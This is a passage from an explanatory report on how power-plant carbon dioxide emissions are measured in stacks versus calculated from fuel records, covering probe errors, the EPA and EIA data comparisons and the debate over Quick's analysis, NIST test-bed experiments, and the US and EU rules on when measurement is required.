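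The same test shows how hard it is to judge readings when the true flow is unknown. Two other probes of the team's own design gave results 5.9% higher at high output and 10% higher at low output when testers rotated them than when they did not. The team suspected that the rotated readings were wrong but could not explain them.

### Better probes in the official methods

EPA added three-dimensional probes to its official methods long before NIST's tests. In the first years of the acid rain programme, power companies complained that Method 2, EPA's standard procedure for the S-probe, worked poorly in some flow conditions. EPA approved additional procedures in August 1999, according to its page on *Method 2F*. Method 2F covers three-dimensional probes, and Method 2H corrects for the slow gas near the wall. In January 2025, EPA's list of *EMC Promulgated Test Methods* still included both, alongside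 Method 2.

The newer procedures are optional. Where each tonne emitted has a price, operators have a reason to pay for a better test if they suspect that the S-probe reads high, but not if their figure is too low. One example is the carbon market of the north-eastern US states, which uses Part 75 data.

Official three-dimensional methods can also give inaccurate results. Tom Martz of the Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body, calculated for the NIST workshop that calibrating a probe with the least accurate instruments Method 2F permits would alone introduce an uncertainty of 5.8%. Better instruments, which are readily available, would reduce this to 1.3%. The skill of testers varies too. When the workshop was held in 2017, only 16 of the more than 350 companies doing such work in the United States had independent accreditation.

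NIST has also developed a non-nulling method, in which the tester does not rotate the probe. Researchers first expose a five-hole probe to thousands of combinations of speed, yaw and pitch in a wind tunnel, then fit equations that calculate all three from the pressures at its holes. According to NIST, the method is four times as fast as an S-probe audit and reliably achieves an uncertainty of 2%. *Faster More Accurate Stack Flow Measurements*, by Filla, Boyd and colleagues, reports that the non-nulling method agreed with the rotating method to within 0.3% in a working stack.

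NIST also says that present methods can be wrong by 20% or more in strong swirl, a much larger error than any probe showed in the simulator results above. The new method is already on the market, but it has weaker regulatory standing than the probes. Airflow Sciences Equipment's *State-of-the-Art Solution for Reliable and Accurate Flow Measurements* advertises a system based on NIST's equations and cites compliance with an American Society of Mechanical Engineers code, which is not an EPA method.

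### Predicting emissions from process sensors

A predictive emissions monitoring system lies between calculation and measurement. It estimates emissions from sensors that the plant already uses to run its boiler or turbine, such as those for fuel flow, temperature, pressure and power output, rather than from a permanent gas analyser or flow monitor in the stack. Engineers first run the plant under a range of conditions while measuring its emissions with temporary stack instruments. They then fit a formula or a statistical model that links the sensor readings to the emissions, and software applies it to new readings.

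Part 75 includes a simple, related method for nitrogen oxides from gas- and oil-fired peaking units, which run mainly when demand for electricity is high. Testers measure the nitrogen oxides emitted per unit of heat at four levels of output and draw a curve through the results. The operator can then calculate emissions from just the fuel flow and the fuel's heating value. For example, if a unit burns 750 million British thermal units (Btu) in an hour and the curve gives 0.12 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million Btu at that level, it emits 90 pounds in that hour. Testers must repeat the measurements every five years.

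The method suits nitrogen oxides, whose amount depends on how hot the flame is and how much air it gets. It is less useful for carbon dioxide, because a model based mainly on fuel flow comes close to the ordinary fuel calculation. It could be more useful where the fuel is hard to meter accurately but the plant has good data on, say, its steam output.

A predictive system reproduces errors in the measurements used to build it, so if the testers' S-probe read 6% high, the model will too. It is also unreliable outside the conditions in which the engineers tested the plant, so a model fitted at between half and full output may be badly wrong at a quarter. It can also miss a change of fuel. If a plant switches to coal with 5% more carbon per unit of heat, a stack analyser will detect the extra carbon dioxide, but a model that uses only steam output will give the same figure as before until somebody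 tests the stack again.

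## What happens when the same power plants are counted both ways

Two US federal agencies have separate carbon dioxide figures for the same power plants. EPA collects the stack measurements that plants report under Part 75. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, collects records of the fuel each plant burned and calculates emissions from them. Researchers have compared the two sets of figures several times to see how far they differ and which is more accurate.

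### National totals and individual plants

Ackerman and Sundquist (2008), in *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets*, matched the agencies' figures for 2,900 plants in 2004. The national totals differed by 3.5%, but the figures for individual plants differed by an average of 16.9%. EPA's figure was higher at some plants and lower at others, so the differences largely cancelled out in the total.

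Some of the difference was unrelated to measurement. EPA counted carbon dioxide from burning wood as zero and left out 70% of the emissions from burning waste, while EIA apparently counted both in full. EPA's data set also included fuel-based figures for plants without stack monitors.

Ackerman and Sundquist therefore looked at smaller groups of plants. At 828 coal, oil and gas plants that relied entirely on stack monitors, the two agencies' totals were 1.4% apart, but their figures for individual plants differed by 16.6% on average. At 898 plants where both agencies started from the same fuel records, the average difference was 1.9%, which shows how much their calculations alone differed.

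A third group of 285 plants had stack monitors on some boilers and fuel calculations for others. The average difference was 24.4%, and at about a fifth of these plants EPA's figure was at least roughly double EIA's. Ackerman and Sundquist could not explain this. A discrepancy that large suggests one agency's records left out a boiler, since a flow monitor that read twice the true value would be unlikely to pass its audit.

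In *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* (2014), Jeffrey Quick of the Utah Geological Survey avoided most of these complications. He chose plants that got more than 99% of their fuel from coal, and left out those that also sold heat or hardly ran. The 210 plants generated more than two-thirds of the country's coal-fired electricity in 2009. He calculated each plant's emissions using an emission factor that depended on where its coal came from.

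On average, stack-measured emissions were 0.7% lower than fuel-based emissions. The difference varied by ±10.8% for about 95% of individual plants. For a plant that emits a million tonnes a year, 10.8% is 108,000 tonnes, worth €8.6 million at €80 a tonne.

Quick's ±10.8% can't be compared directly with Ackerman and Sundquist's 16.6%, which is an average difference. If Quick's differences follow a bell curve and 95% of them lie within 10.8%, their average size is about 4.3%, roughly a quarter of Ackerman and Sundquist's figure. The two studies cover different years, but much of the earlier discrepancy probably came from small plants and mismatched records.

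The small average difference is also surprising given NIST's tests, in which S-probe audits read 5 to 6% high. If every American stack monitor had that error, the stack figures would have been well above the fuel figures. Perhaps the probe's error is smaller in most real stacks than it was in NIST's model, or corrections for slow gas near the wall offset it. The fuel figures could also be too high by a similar amount, which the comparison would not reveal.

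### Using electricity output to locate the error

To find out which figures were wrong, Quick divided both emissions figures for each plant by the electricity the plant generated, which gave pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

The averages were almost the same, 2,062 pounds (about 935 kg) from the stack data and 2,074 from the fuel data. But the stack figures varied more from plant to plant, with a standard deviation of 178 pounds, compared with 137 for the fuel figures. Random error adds to the variation caused by real differences between plants, so Quick took the wider spread as a sign of larger errors in the stack data.

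He then fitted straight lines to predict each set of figures from the other. Using the fuel figures to predict the stack figures gave a slope of 1.01, so a plant whose fuel figure was 100 pounds above average tended to have a stack figure 101 pounds above average. Using the stack figures to predict the fuel figures gave a slope of 0.60, so a plant whose stack figure was 100 pounds above average tended to have a fuel figure 60 pounds above average.

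Random error in the quantity used for prediction flattens a line this way, an effect called attenuation bias. Some plants have high stack figures partly because their monitors happened to read high, and that error does not appear in the coal records. Quick concluded that most of the disagreement came from errors in the stack measurements.

The slopes add less evidence than they seem to, because they follow directly from the two spreads and the correlation between the figures, which was 0.78:

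0.78 × 178/137 = 1.01

0.78 × 137/178 = 0.60

Quick's argument therefore depends on why the stack figures vary more. If the fuel figures are exactly right and the monitors add random error, the slopes should be 1 and (137/178)², or 0.59, very close to what he found.

Suppose that the stack figures are exactly right and the fuel figures miss some of the real differences between plants. If the missing part is unrelated to the fuel figure, the expected slopes are again 1 and 0.59, so the regression cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

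### The dispute over Quick's method

Kevin Gurney of Arizona State University and his colleagues Huang and Coltin made a similar objection in 2014. In a passage Quick quotes in his reply, they wrote that "we have no knowledge of the true variation". The stack monitors might have recorded real differences that the fuel data missed.

This is possible, but it requires an unusual kind of error. Ordinary mistakes in weighing coal would make the fuel figures vary more. For them to vary less, they would have to be too low at the dirtiest plants and too high at the cleanest. That could happen if plants estimated their coal use from their electricity output and a standard efficiency. Some did estimate the fuel burned in individual boilers, which was one reason Quick compared whole plants. Using an average emission factor could also hide differences in the coal, but Quick put the error in his factors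 at only ±1.3%. His conclusion is more plausible than the opposite one, although the regression does not prove it.

Gurney and his colleagues also objected to dividing both sets by electricity output, because the output figures came from the same EPA database as the stack data. Quick repeated the analysis with output figures from EIA's database and got the same result, which answers the objection about the choice of database. However, an unusually high figure still need not be an error, because less efficient plants emit more per megawatt-hour.

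As an alternative, the critics compared the logarithms of total emissions, which gave slopes close to 1 in both directions. Quick rejected this test because the logarithms differed by only ±0.7%, compared with ±10.8% for the emissions. That is a poor reason to reject it, because the 0.7% is a percentage of the logarithm.

A better reason is that plants differ so much in size that measurement error barely changes the slope. If plants typically differ in size by a factor of two, a random error with a standard deviation of 5.4%, half of Quick's 10.8%, would lower the slope only from 1 to about 0.994. We would therefore expect slopes near 1 even if the stack monitors caused all the disagreement.

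In a second exchange, the critics said that repeated measurements at a single plant would be more convincing. Nobody can measure the same year's emissions again, but many plants have several monitoring systems, usually one for each boiler. If the systems make independent random errors, some should cancel in the plant's total. Quick compared 173 plants and found that the stack and fuel figures agreed more closely at plants with several systems.

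This is stronger evidence than the regression, but it is not conclusive. Plants with several boilers may also be larger and receive more coal deliveries, which would reduce the random errors in their fuel figures too.

Quick also argued that the strong correlation between the two sets of figures left less than a 0.1% chance that the stack figures were the true ones. But his statistical test shows only that the sets are related, which they would also be if the stack figures were right and the fuel figures captured most, but not all, of the real differences.

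### How large the fuel errors could be

Quick also estimated the error in the fuel figures directly. With typical values for the plants he studied, his formula for the percentage error is approximately

√(1.3² + (7.1 × s)² + (0.25 × (1 − s))²/n + 1²/n + 1²/n)

Here, 1.3 is the error in the emission factor, s is the share of the year's coal accounted for by a change in the stockpile (typically 5%), and n is the number of deliveries. Scales weigh each delivery to within 0.25%, and sampling and laboratory tests of the heating value each add an error of about 1%.

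The result is about 2.0% for a single delivery and about 1.4% for a hundred, with nearly all of the latter coming from the emission factor. Across the 210 plants, Quick's estimates ranged from ±1.3% to ±7.2% and averaged ±1.6%. He suggested testing the carbon content of every delivery, which would reduce the average to ±1.0%. At $200 for each of about 23,300 deliveries, the tests would have cost $4.7 million.

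Quick described his estimates as minimums, and his formula does understate the stockpile error. It applies the survey error only to the change in the stockpile, although surveyors measure the whole heap each time. The coal plant in the earlier example burns a million tonnes a year and keeps 200,000 tonnes in its yard. If each survey is uncertain by 5%, the stockpile error would be 1.4% of the coal burned, even if the heap barely changed. Quick's formula gives about 0.4%. Correcting the stockpile error would raise the plant's total error from 1.4% to about 1.9%.

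He also left out limestone and other materials that plants use to clean their exhaust gas, which made the fuel figures up to 3.2% too low. Ignoring carbon left in the ash made them 0.3 to 4.4% too high.

Gurney and his colleagues objected that nobody had checked whether the plants achieved the accuracy Quick assumed. The 0.25%, for example, is a standard for commercial scales, not a test result from the plants. But the fuel errors would have to be much larger to change the conclusion. If the errors in the two sets are independent, taking 1.6% for the fuel figures leaves

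√(10.8² − 1.6²) = 10.7%

for the stack figures. For the two methods to be equally inaccurate, each would need an error of about 7.6%. Quick tried far worse assumptions, with scales wrong by 5% and stockpile surveys by 15%. The fuel error rose to about 3%, which still left 10.4% for the stack measurements.

### Evidence from flow audits

The audit records provide separate evidence against the stack monitors. Quick found that 112 of the plants had used only one official method to check their flow monitors in 2009. The stack figures were significantly higher than the fuel figures where testers used Method 2, the standard S-probe procedure, and significantly lower where they combined a probe method with Method 2H, which corrects for slow gas near the wall.

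A tester's choice of method cannot affect how much coal the plant weighed. Plants chose their own methods and may differ in other ways, but there is no obvious reason why errors in their coal records would follow the same pattern. The difference between methods therefore probably comes from the flow measurement. Some audits probably led to readings that were too high and others to readings that were too low, which helps to explain why the average difference across all plants was so small.

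Errors in the gas analysers are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Quick calculated that even if each daily calibration had a random error of 10%, the error in the annual total would be at most 0.8%. An error in a flow audit lasts much longer, because the plant may rely on the result for six months or a year.

Flow bias linked to the audit method explained less than half of the extra variation in the stack figures. Quick could not identify the cause of the rest. He suggested that random errors in the audits might contribute, since a plant has only one or two audits a year, too few for those errors to average out.

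### Missing boilers and other reporting errors

Gurney's team published its own comparison in 2016. According to ASU News' *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds*, the two methods' monthly figures differed by about 13% in either direction at a fifth of US plants, and by about 6% at half of them. The median difference across all plants was less than 3%.

A small difference between the two estimates can matter when a rule requires emissions to fall by a set amount. If a state has to cut emissions by 30%, a 3% difference between the two estimates of its current emissions equals 10% of the required cut. Gurney's team found that in a third of states the difference was more than 10% of the cut that a federal climate plan would have required.

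Quick later worked with Marland to separate the errors they could correct from those they could not. In *Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants*, Quick and Marland (2019) examined 1,065 plants that each emitted more than 25,000 tons in 2013. They corrected the fuel figures for inaccurate emission factors, plant-based fuels and the materials used to clean exhaust gas. They corrected the stack figures by adding emissions from boilers that the data had left out.

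At about 11% of the plants, the records contained errors that could not be corrected objectively. The two figures for these plants sometimes differed by more than 20%, because a boiler was missing, the records confused one plant with another, or the data covered the wrong period. Comparing two sets of records is a good way to find such mistakes because they are large and traceable. Random measurement errors remained after the corrections.

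### Five stack figures at one Chinese plant

Recent comparisons from China examine the instruments in more detail. Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study on online monitoring methods for carbon dioxide emissions*, compared five ways of measuring emissions from a 700-megawatt coal unit over 60 days. Their benchmark was a fuel calculation that inferred the coal's carbon content from the plant's routine tests. Over six months, this calculation had agreed to within 0.3% with one based on laboratory carbon measurements.

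| Flow monitor | Carbon dioxide | Moisture | Difference from fuel calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitot probe at one point | Analyser | Sensor | −11.5% |
| Ultrasonic | Analyser | Sensor | +7.7% |
| Ultrasonic | Analyser | Estimated from gas temperature | +4.6% |
| Ultrasonic | Calculated from oxygen | Sensor | +9.7% |
| Ultrasonic | Calculated from oxygen | Estimated from gas temperature | +7.1% |

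The ultrasonic system gave a result about 22% higher than the pitot system, although both used the same carbon dioxide analyser. Each system also had its own moisture, temperature and pressure sensors, but Han and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the flow monitors. Both monitors had passed an outside audit, but an audit covers only some operating conditions, and the two monitors behaved differently as the plant's output changed.

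For the ultrasonic system with the analyser and moisture sensor, averaging over 20 days reduced the random scatter, but the average difference stayed close to 9%. Han and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the differences fell from 5.5% for daily results to 1.1% for 20-day averages, about as expected for independent random errors.

The benchmark has its own weaknesses. Both fuel calculations behind it use the same coal weights, so a faulty belt weigher would affect them equally. The results also depend on the carbon factor used. When Han and colleagues applied a standard Chinese factor to infer carbon from heating value, the calculated emissions rose by 17%, which is more than any stack method differed from the benchmark.

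Han and colleagues also calculated emissions from oxygen to investigate a change during the test. For the first 20 days, the analyser and the oxygen calculation gave similar emissions, but then the oxygen calculation gave clearly higher ones. Both used the same flow readings, so the flow monitor could not have caused the difference. Calibrations and outside checks found no fault in the sensors. They concluded that the plant had probably switched to a different coal, which would change the relation between oxygen and carbon dioxide.

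China has also run a national trial, which began with 22 generating units in 2021 and added 92 in 2023. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *Analysis of International Experience in Continuous Monitoring of CO2 Emissions* that the stack and fuel figures broadly agreed. They warn against judging stack monitors by fuel calculations whose accuracy is unknown. Europe has fewer plants to compare, because only 96 of the 8,757 installations they count in the EU carbon market measured carbon dioxide continuously.

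Uncertainty estimates for both methods can be too low. At a coal-fired heating plant in South Korea, fuel calculations for one month in 2011 were 12 to 19% below the stack measurement. The stack figure had an estimated uncertainty of up to 4.5%, and the most precise fuel figure had one of 3.4%. Together, these uncertainties allow for a difference of about 5.6%, so at least one of them must have left out a substantial error.

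Flow was the largest source of uncertainty in the Korean stack measurement. *Carbon emission uncertainty assessment by CEMS in gas-fired power plants* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found the same at a Chinese gas plant, where it estimated the uncertainty of the stack figure at about 5%.

### A fire that releases a known amount

The true emissions of a working power plant are unknown, so NIST tested stack measurement with a large natural gas burner in its fire research laboratory. A hood captures the exhaust and sends it through a duct 1.5 metres wide that serves as the stack.

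*Using the National Fire Research Laboratory as a Test Bed* (Bryant, Johnson and Bundy, 2015) describes how a team metered the gas, analysed its composition and calculated how much carbon dioxide it would produce. The meter and the composition analysis were traceable to national standards, and the calculated amount had an uncertainty of 0.8%. In the duct, the team measured the flow with S-probes and the carbon dioxide with an analyser, and estimated the uncertainty at 3.6%.

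On average, the duct measurements were 2.4% lower than the calculated amount, and individual results varied by ±6.7% around that average. Good equipment could therefore come close to the true value, although single measurements varied by more than the team's uncertainty estimate.

The largest source of uncertainty in the duct measurements was the width of the duct, which the team knew to within about 12 millimetres, or 0.8%, as a standard deviation. Because the area depends on the square of the width, this alone made the flow uncertain by 1.6%, again as a standard deviation. A duct 18 millimetres wider than the team's figure would explain the whole 2.4% shortfall. If the team had known the exact width, the uncertainty would have fallen from 3.6% to about 1.7%.

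Bryant, Bundy and Zong describe the burner as an 8-megawatt unit in *Comparing Methods for Determining Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Stationary Sources*, but the fires in the published results produced only about 1 to 2 megawatts of heat. The burner also used natural gas, which is much more uniform than coal. The experiment tests how well instruments in a duct measure a known amount of carbon dioxide, but it does not show that a coal plant's fuel records are equally accurate. Participants in a NIST workshop recommended repeating the comparison at real power plants.

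### What a third measurement can add

NIST has since tested another way to check the flow in the same laboratory. Researchers release a tracer gas into the duct at a known rate and measure how diluted it becomes. If they release one litre per second and it makes up 50 millionths of the gas downstream, the total flow is 20,000 litres per second. The results agreed with the usual flow probe's measurements within the estimated uncertainty of 3 to 4%.

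A third independent estimate can show which method is least accurate, something two estimates cannot do. Suppose researchers estimate emissions at many plants from fuel records, stack monitors and tracer tests. If the errors are independent, the stack monitors' error is

√((A² + B² − C²)/2)

where A is the typical difference between the stack and fuel figures, B between the stack and tracer figures, and C between the fuel and tracer figures, all as standard deviations. If A is 5.4%, B is 6.1% and C is 3.2%, the error is 5.3% for the stack monitors. The same method gives about 1% for the fuel records and 3% for the tracer tests.

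Electricity output alone cannot fill this role, because converting it to emissions requires knowing the plant's efficiency and the carbon content of its fuel. Similarly, a data centre's electricity use does not directly give the number of operations performed. The tracer test would not be independent if engineers had used it to adjust the stack monitor. The calculation also would not reveal an error that all three estimates shared.

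## When emissions rules require measurement and when they accept calculation

The comparisons of coal plants suggest that fuel records usually give a more accurate figure for carbon dioxide than stack measurements do. American coal plants still measure it in the stack. Operators in the EU may choose either method, and about 97% of installations there use no stack monitors for greenhouse gases. The American rules make more sense given that the same stacks also emit other gases, some of which are much harder to calculate than carbon dioxide.

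### Power plants in the United States

Part 75, the monitoring rules for the acid rain programme, generally applies to units that burn fossil fuel and drive a generator of more than 25 megawatts. *Part 75 Monitoring Methodologies* (McKinney, Tafoya and Zintgraff, 2023), an analysis by EPA staff, sets out which units may use which method. Units that burn coal must use stack monitors. Units that burn gas or oil can instead meter their fuel, have samples tested and calculate their sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide emissions.

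The sulphur content of coal varies, and many plants remove part of the sulphur from the exhaust, so sulphur dioxide emissions are hard to estimate accurately from fuel records alone. Natural gas contains so little sulphur that even a large percentage error in estimating its emissions amounts to few tonnes.

Operators of coal units have little reason to use the fuel calculation that Part 75 allows for carbon dioxide. They already need a flow monitor to report sulphur dioxide by weight. They also need a carbon dioxide or oxygen analyser, which shows how much surplus air has diluted the exhaust, to report nitrogen oxides per unit of heat. With this equipment, they can measure carbon dioxide at almost no extra cost.

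The smallest emitters need neither stack monitors nor fuel meters. A gas or oil unit that emits less than 25 tons of sulphur dioxide and 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year can calculate its emissions by multiplying its operating hours by its maximum hourly heat input and a default emission factor. If such a unit is rated at 200 million Btu an hour and runs for 400 hours at half output, it burns 40,000 million Btu of fuel but reports emissions for 80,000 million. An operator that finds this overestimate too costly can use its fuel records for the heat input.

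McKinney and colleagues calculated how much of each gas the monitors in the stack capture:

| Gas | Units that measure it in the stack | Share of emissions measured in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 15% | 96% |
| Carbon dioxide | 15% | 58% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 75% | 78% |

The 15% of units with measured carbon dioxide emissions are mostly large. On average, each emits about eight times as much carbon dioxide as a unit with calculated emissions. They account for an even larger share of sulphur dioxide than of carbon dioxide, because gas-fired units emit plenty of carbon dioxide but hardly any sulphur.

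McKinney and colleagues call stack monitoring "the most accurate and quality assured monitoring method". This is plausible for nitrogen oxides and for sulphur dioxide from coal. For carbon dioxide from coal, Quick's comparison of 210 plants suggests that calculating emissions from fuel is more accurate.

### Four methods in the US greenhouse gas reporting rule

A separate American rule, Part 98, requires about 8,200 large emitters across the economy to report their greenhouse gases but does not charge them for the emissions. *General Stationary Fuel Combustion Sources*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), contains the rules for boilers, turbines and furnaces outside the main power-plant programme. The rules allow four methods of obtaining the emissions figure, called tiers, a term the EU uses for levels of accuracy.

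| Tier | Method | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel quantity × default heating value × default emission factor | Units rated at up to 250 million Btu an hour, and biomass in units of any size |
| 2 | Fuel quantity × measured heating value × default emission factor | Units up to the same limit, and natural gas or light fuel oil in larger ones |
| 3 | Fuel quantity × measured carbon content × 44/12 | Most other fuels in larger units |
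| 4 | Continuous stack measurement | Any unit that opts in, and some that have to |

A rating of 250 million Btu an hour is about 73 megawatts of heat. A coal boiler of that size running at full output for 8,000 hours a year would emit roughly 190,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide annually.

Operators can always choose a more demanding tier. With some exceptions, an operator that already tests its fuel's heating value as often as the rule specifies has to use the results instead of a default, which rules out tier 1.

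A large unit has to use tier 4 only if it meets six conditions. It must be rated above 250 million Btu an hour (or, for waste incinerators, 600 tons of waste a day), burn mainly solid fossil fuel or municipal waste, and have run for more than 1,000 hours in at least one year since 2005. Another regulation or the plant's permit must already require continuous monitors, the monitors must include a certified gas analyser or flow monitor, and the operator must be required to test them regularly.

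A large coal boiler with any kind of gas analyser, even one that measures only sulphur dioxide, may have to add a carbon dioxide analyser and a flow monitor. Smaller units have to use tier 4 only if they already have both instruments. A large coal boiler can stay with tier 3 if no other rule requires it to have monitors. Two identical boilers in different states may therefore report by different methods, which makes their figures harder to compare.

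The rule also covers plants that divert part of their exhaust, for example to recover its heat, and release it through a separate stack without monitors. The operator must test that stack at least once a year, with at least three one-hour runs, and use the results to estimate its emissions for the year. The plant's total then combines a continuous measurement with an estimate based on a few hours of testing.

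Part 98 may not last, because on 16 September 2025 EPA proposed to end the reporting duty for 46 categories of emitters (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). The proposal does not cover Part 75. EPA expected to complete the repeal by October 2026 (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026), but it has not done so, and the reporting duty remains in force for now. In a notice of 13 October, EPA (2026) postponed the deadline for 2025 reports for the second time, to 10 March 2027, partly to give itself more time to consider comments on the proposal. Many of the comments came from companies that wanted to keep at least part of the programme, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (*With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*).

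### Free choice for carbon dioxide in the EU

In the first two trading periods of the EU ETS, from 2005 to 2012, calculation was the standard method. An operator that wanted to measure carbon dioxide had to show that measurement would be more accurate than a calculation that met the highest requirements, which is hard to prove at a working plant. Operators have not had to show this since the third trading period began in 2013.

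Under the current regulation, an operator can choose to calculate or measure its carbon dioxide emissions, if the stack system meets the accuracy requirements and the authority approves the plan. Where the rules prescribe a particular calculation for an industry, an operator may measure instead. But to use a different calculation, it must show that the prescribed one is unworkable or too expensive, or that the alternative is more accurate.

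Few operators have chosen to measure. In 2024, the European Commission counted 274 installations with continuous monitors, or 3.2% of the total. Of these, 221 measured carbon dioxide, 40 measured nitrous oxide and 13 measured both. The Commission says this is because measurement takes money and expertise that many smaller operators lack.

The number of installations that measured carbon dioxide, 234, is more than twice the 96 that Zhang and colleagues counted in their review. Part of the increase may come from municipal waste incinerators, which had to start reporting in 2024. Their fuel is hard to sample, and many already have stack instruments for other pollutants.

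At 163 of the 274 installations, the measured gas included carbon dioxide from biomass. Emissions from qualifying biomass count as zero, but an analyser cannot distinguish them from fossil carbon dioxide. To find the biomass share, operators can use fuel records or have gas samples tested for radiocarbon, which is present in recently grown plants but has decayed away in fossil fuels. If a stack emits 100,000 tonnes and 40% comes from qualifying biomass, the operator should pay for 60,000 tonnes. If the laboratory puts the biomass share at 42%, the operator pays for only 58,000 tonnes, an error of 3.3%, however accurate the stack monitor is.

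The European Commission's July 2026 *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive 2003/87/EC and Decision (EU) 2015/1814* would gradually bring municipal waste incineration into the EU carbon market (EU ETS). Incinerators emit about 40 million tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year, so errors in their figures would then cost money. The proposal amends the EU ETS directive, but the rules on choosing a method are in the separate monitoring regulation.

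### Nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants

EU operators must measure their emissions of nitrous oxide rather than calculate them. This greenhouse gas escapes during the production of nitric acid and a few other chemicals. One tonne of it counts as 265 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Plants make nitric acid by passing ammonia and air over a hot metal gauze that acts as a catalyst. Most of the nitrogen in the ammonia becomes nitric oxide, which the plant turns into acid. Some becomes ordinary nitrogen gas, and a small part becomes nitrous oxide. The proportions depend on the temperature, the pressure and the condition of the gauze, which wears out. Many plants use a second catalyst to destroy the nitrous oxide before it reaches the stack, and this catalyst also becomes less effective over time.

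Suppose a plant makes 500,000 tonnes of acid a year and forms 7 kg of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. That is 3,500 tonnes of nitrous oxide, equivalent to about 930,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the second catalyst destroys 90% of it, emissions are about 93,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. If the catalyst deteriorates and destroys only 80%, emissions double and the plant needs another €7.4 million of allowances at €80 a tonne. Its ammonia purchases and acid output stay the same, so no calculation based on them would reveal the change.

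Part of a "measured" figure can come from a calculation. The operator has to measure the concentration, but it may calculate the gas flow from a balance of what enters and leaves the process, such as air, raw materials and product. This avoids the difficulty of measuring a swirling flow, but the result depends partly on the plant's production records.

### Checking a measurement with a calculation

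An EU operator that measures its carbon dioxide must also calculate the year's emissions from the same sources. The calculation does not have to meet the usual accuracy requirements, so it can use default factors. An operator that calculates its emissions does not have to install a stack monitor as a check. One likely reason is the difference in cost, since a plant normally has fuel records anyway.

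A calculation is a useful check because fuel records do not share a flow monitor's bias. The smallest error the check can reveal depends on the accuracy of both figures. If each is uncertain by 5% and their errors are independent, differences of up to √(5² + 5²), or about 7%, are unremarkable. The check would probably reveal that one set of records omitted a boiler producing a quarter of the emissions, but not that the flow monitor read 4% high. The regulation sets no limit on how far apart the two figures may be.

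The check is also weaker if the operator calculates the gas flow from fuel and air inputs, because a mistake in the fuel weight could raise or lower both figures.

The regulation exempts nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants. In the example above, a calculation from production records would miss a doubling of emissions, so agreement with it would be weak evidence of accuracy.

It also exempts gas that a plant sends into a transport network or to an underground storage site. A second meter can serve the same purpose there, because the sender and the receiver can both measure the amount. If the sender records 100,000 tonnes and the receiver 98,000, both report the average, 99,000, provided the instruments' uncertainty can explain the gap. Otherwise, they must agree on a cautious adjustment that the authority approves. For these transfers, one article of the European Commission regulation still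 requires measurement, while another, amended in 2024, accepts either method.

Operators that measure emissions also rely on estimates when an instrument fails. They replace a missing concentration with the average plus twice the standard deviation. If the concentration averages 12% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, they use 13%, which overstates emissions by about 8% and gives them a reason to repair the analyser. They have to estimate a missing flow reading from a mass or energy balance.

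### Ships, aircraft and fuel suppliers

Shipping joined the EU ETS in 2024, and companies reported 89.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for that year. EU law offers them four ways to monitor a ship:

- take the fuel quantity from the supplier's delivery notes and check the fuel left in the tanks at the start and end of each period
- read the levels in the ship's fuel tanks
- meter the fuel flowing to the engines and boilers
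- measure the emissions directly in the exhaust

The first three methods calculate emissions from the fuel a ship burns. A company that measures carbon dioxide directly must also report how much fuel the ship burned, which it calculates from the measured carbon dioxide. A company can also combine these methods.

Delivery notes do not work for every ship. Tankers that carry liquefied natural gas often burn gas that evaporates from their cargo, which no supplier delivered as fuel. Most other ships buy fuel with a well-known carbon content, so all four methods should give similar results and the law has little reason to prescribe one.

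Since January 2026, the EU ETS has also covered ships' emissions of methane and nitrous oxide. In engines that run on natural gas, some methane passes through unburnt, and the share depends on the type of engine and how hard it is working. If 3% of 1,000 tonnes of methane escapes, it has the same warming effect as about 840 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and if 4% escapes, about 1,120 tonnes. Fuel records cannot show how much escaped, but the rules still let companies use default percentages for each type of engine.

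The Commission's July 2026 proposals would extend the shipping rules to more emissions. Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships, expects an agreement in 2027, according to its notice *ETS, MRV and Fuel EU Maritime Revision Proposal (July 2026)* (2026).

Airlines must calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from fuel consumption. In a second EU carbon market, which covers heating and road fuels, fuel suppliers report the emissions. A supplier can calculate all its customers' emissions from its sales, whereas measuring them would require an instrument in every exhaust pipe and chimney.

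### The reasons for requiring measurement

The rules are strictest where emissions cannot be determined from the inputs. Operators of American gas-fired units can calculate their carbon dioxide emissions but usually have to measure nitrogen oxides, which depend on conditions in the flame. If McKinney and colleagues' percentages all refer to the same units, at least 60% of units measure nitrogen oxides in the stack but not carbon dioxide. EU law lets installations that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year use simplified monitoring plans, unless their activity falls under the nitrous oxide rules.

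Lawmakers sometimes accept calculation even when there are physical reasons to measure. American peaking units can estimate nitrogen oxides from a curve fitted to earlier tests, and ships can use default percentages for methane. Peaking units run for few hours, and ships would need instruments that work reliably at sea, so the cost of measuring can outweigh those reasons.

Emissions rules do not always require measurement when a fuel's composition varies. Coal varies, but Part 98 allows operators of large coal boilers without the relevant monitors to analyse its carbon content instead, and EU law lets any coal plant operator do so. Under Part 98, the operator of a municipal waste incinerator that does not have to use tier 4 can estimate the heat released from the steam produced and multiply it by a default emission factor. This avoids weighing and sampling the waste, but the factor could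 be wrong if, for example, the waste contained more plastic than usual. A stack monitor would detect the extra carbon dioxide.

Much of the American system depends on which instruments plants already have. Three of the six conditions for tier 4 concern monitors that another rule already requires, and coal plants under Part 75 need most of the same equipment anyway to measure other pollutants. Having the equipment makes measurement cheaper but not more accurate. EU law has no equivalent condition, so a plant that measures its sulphur dioxide can still calculate its carbon dioxide.

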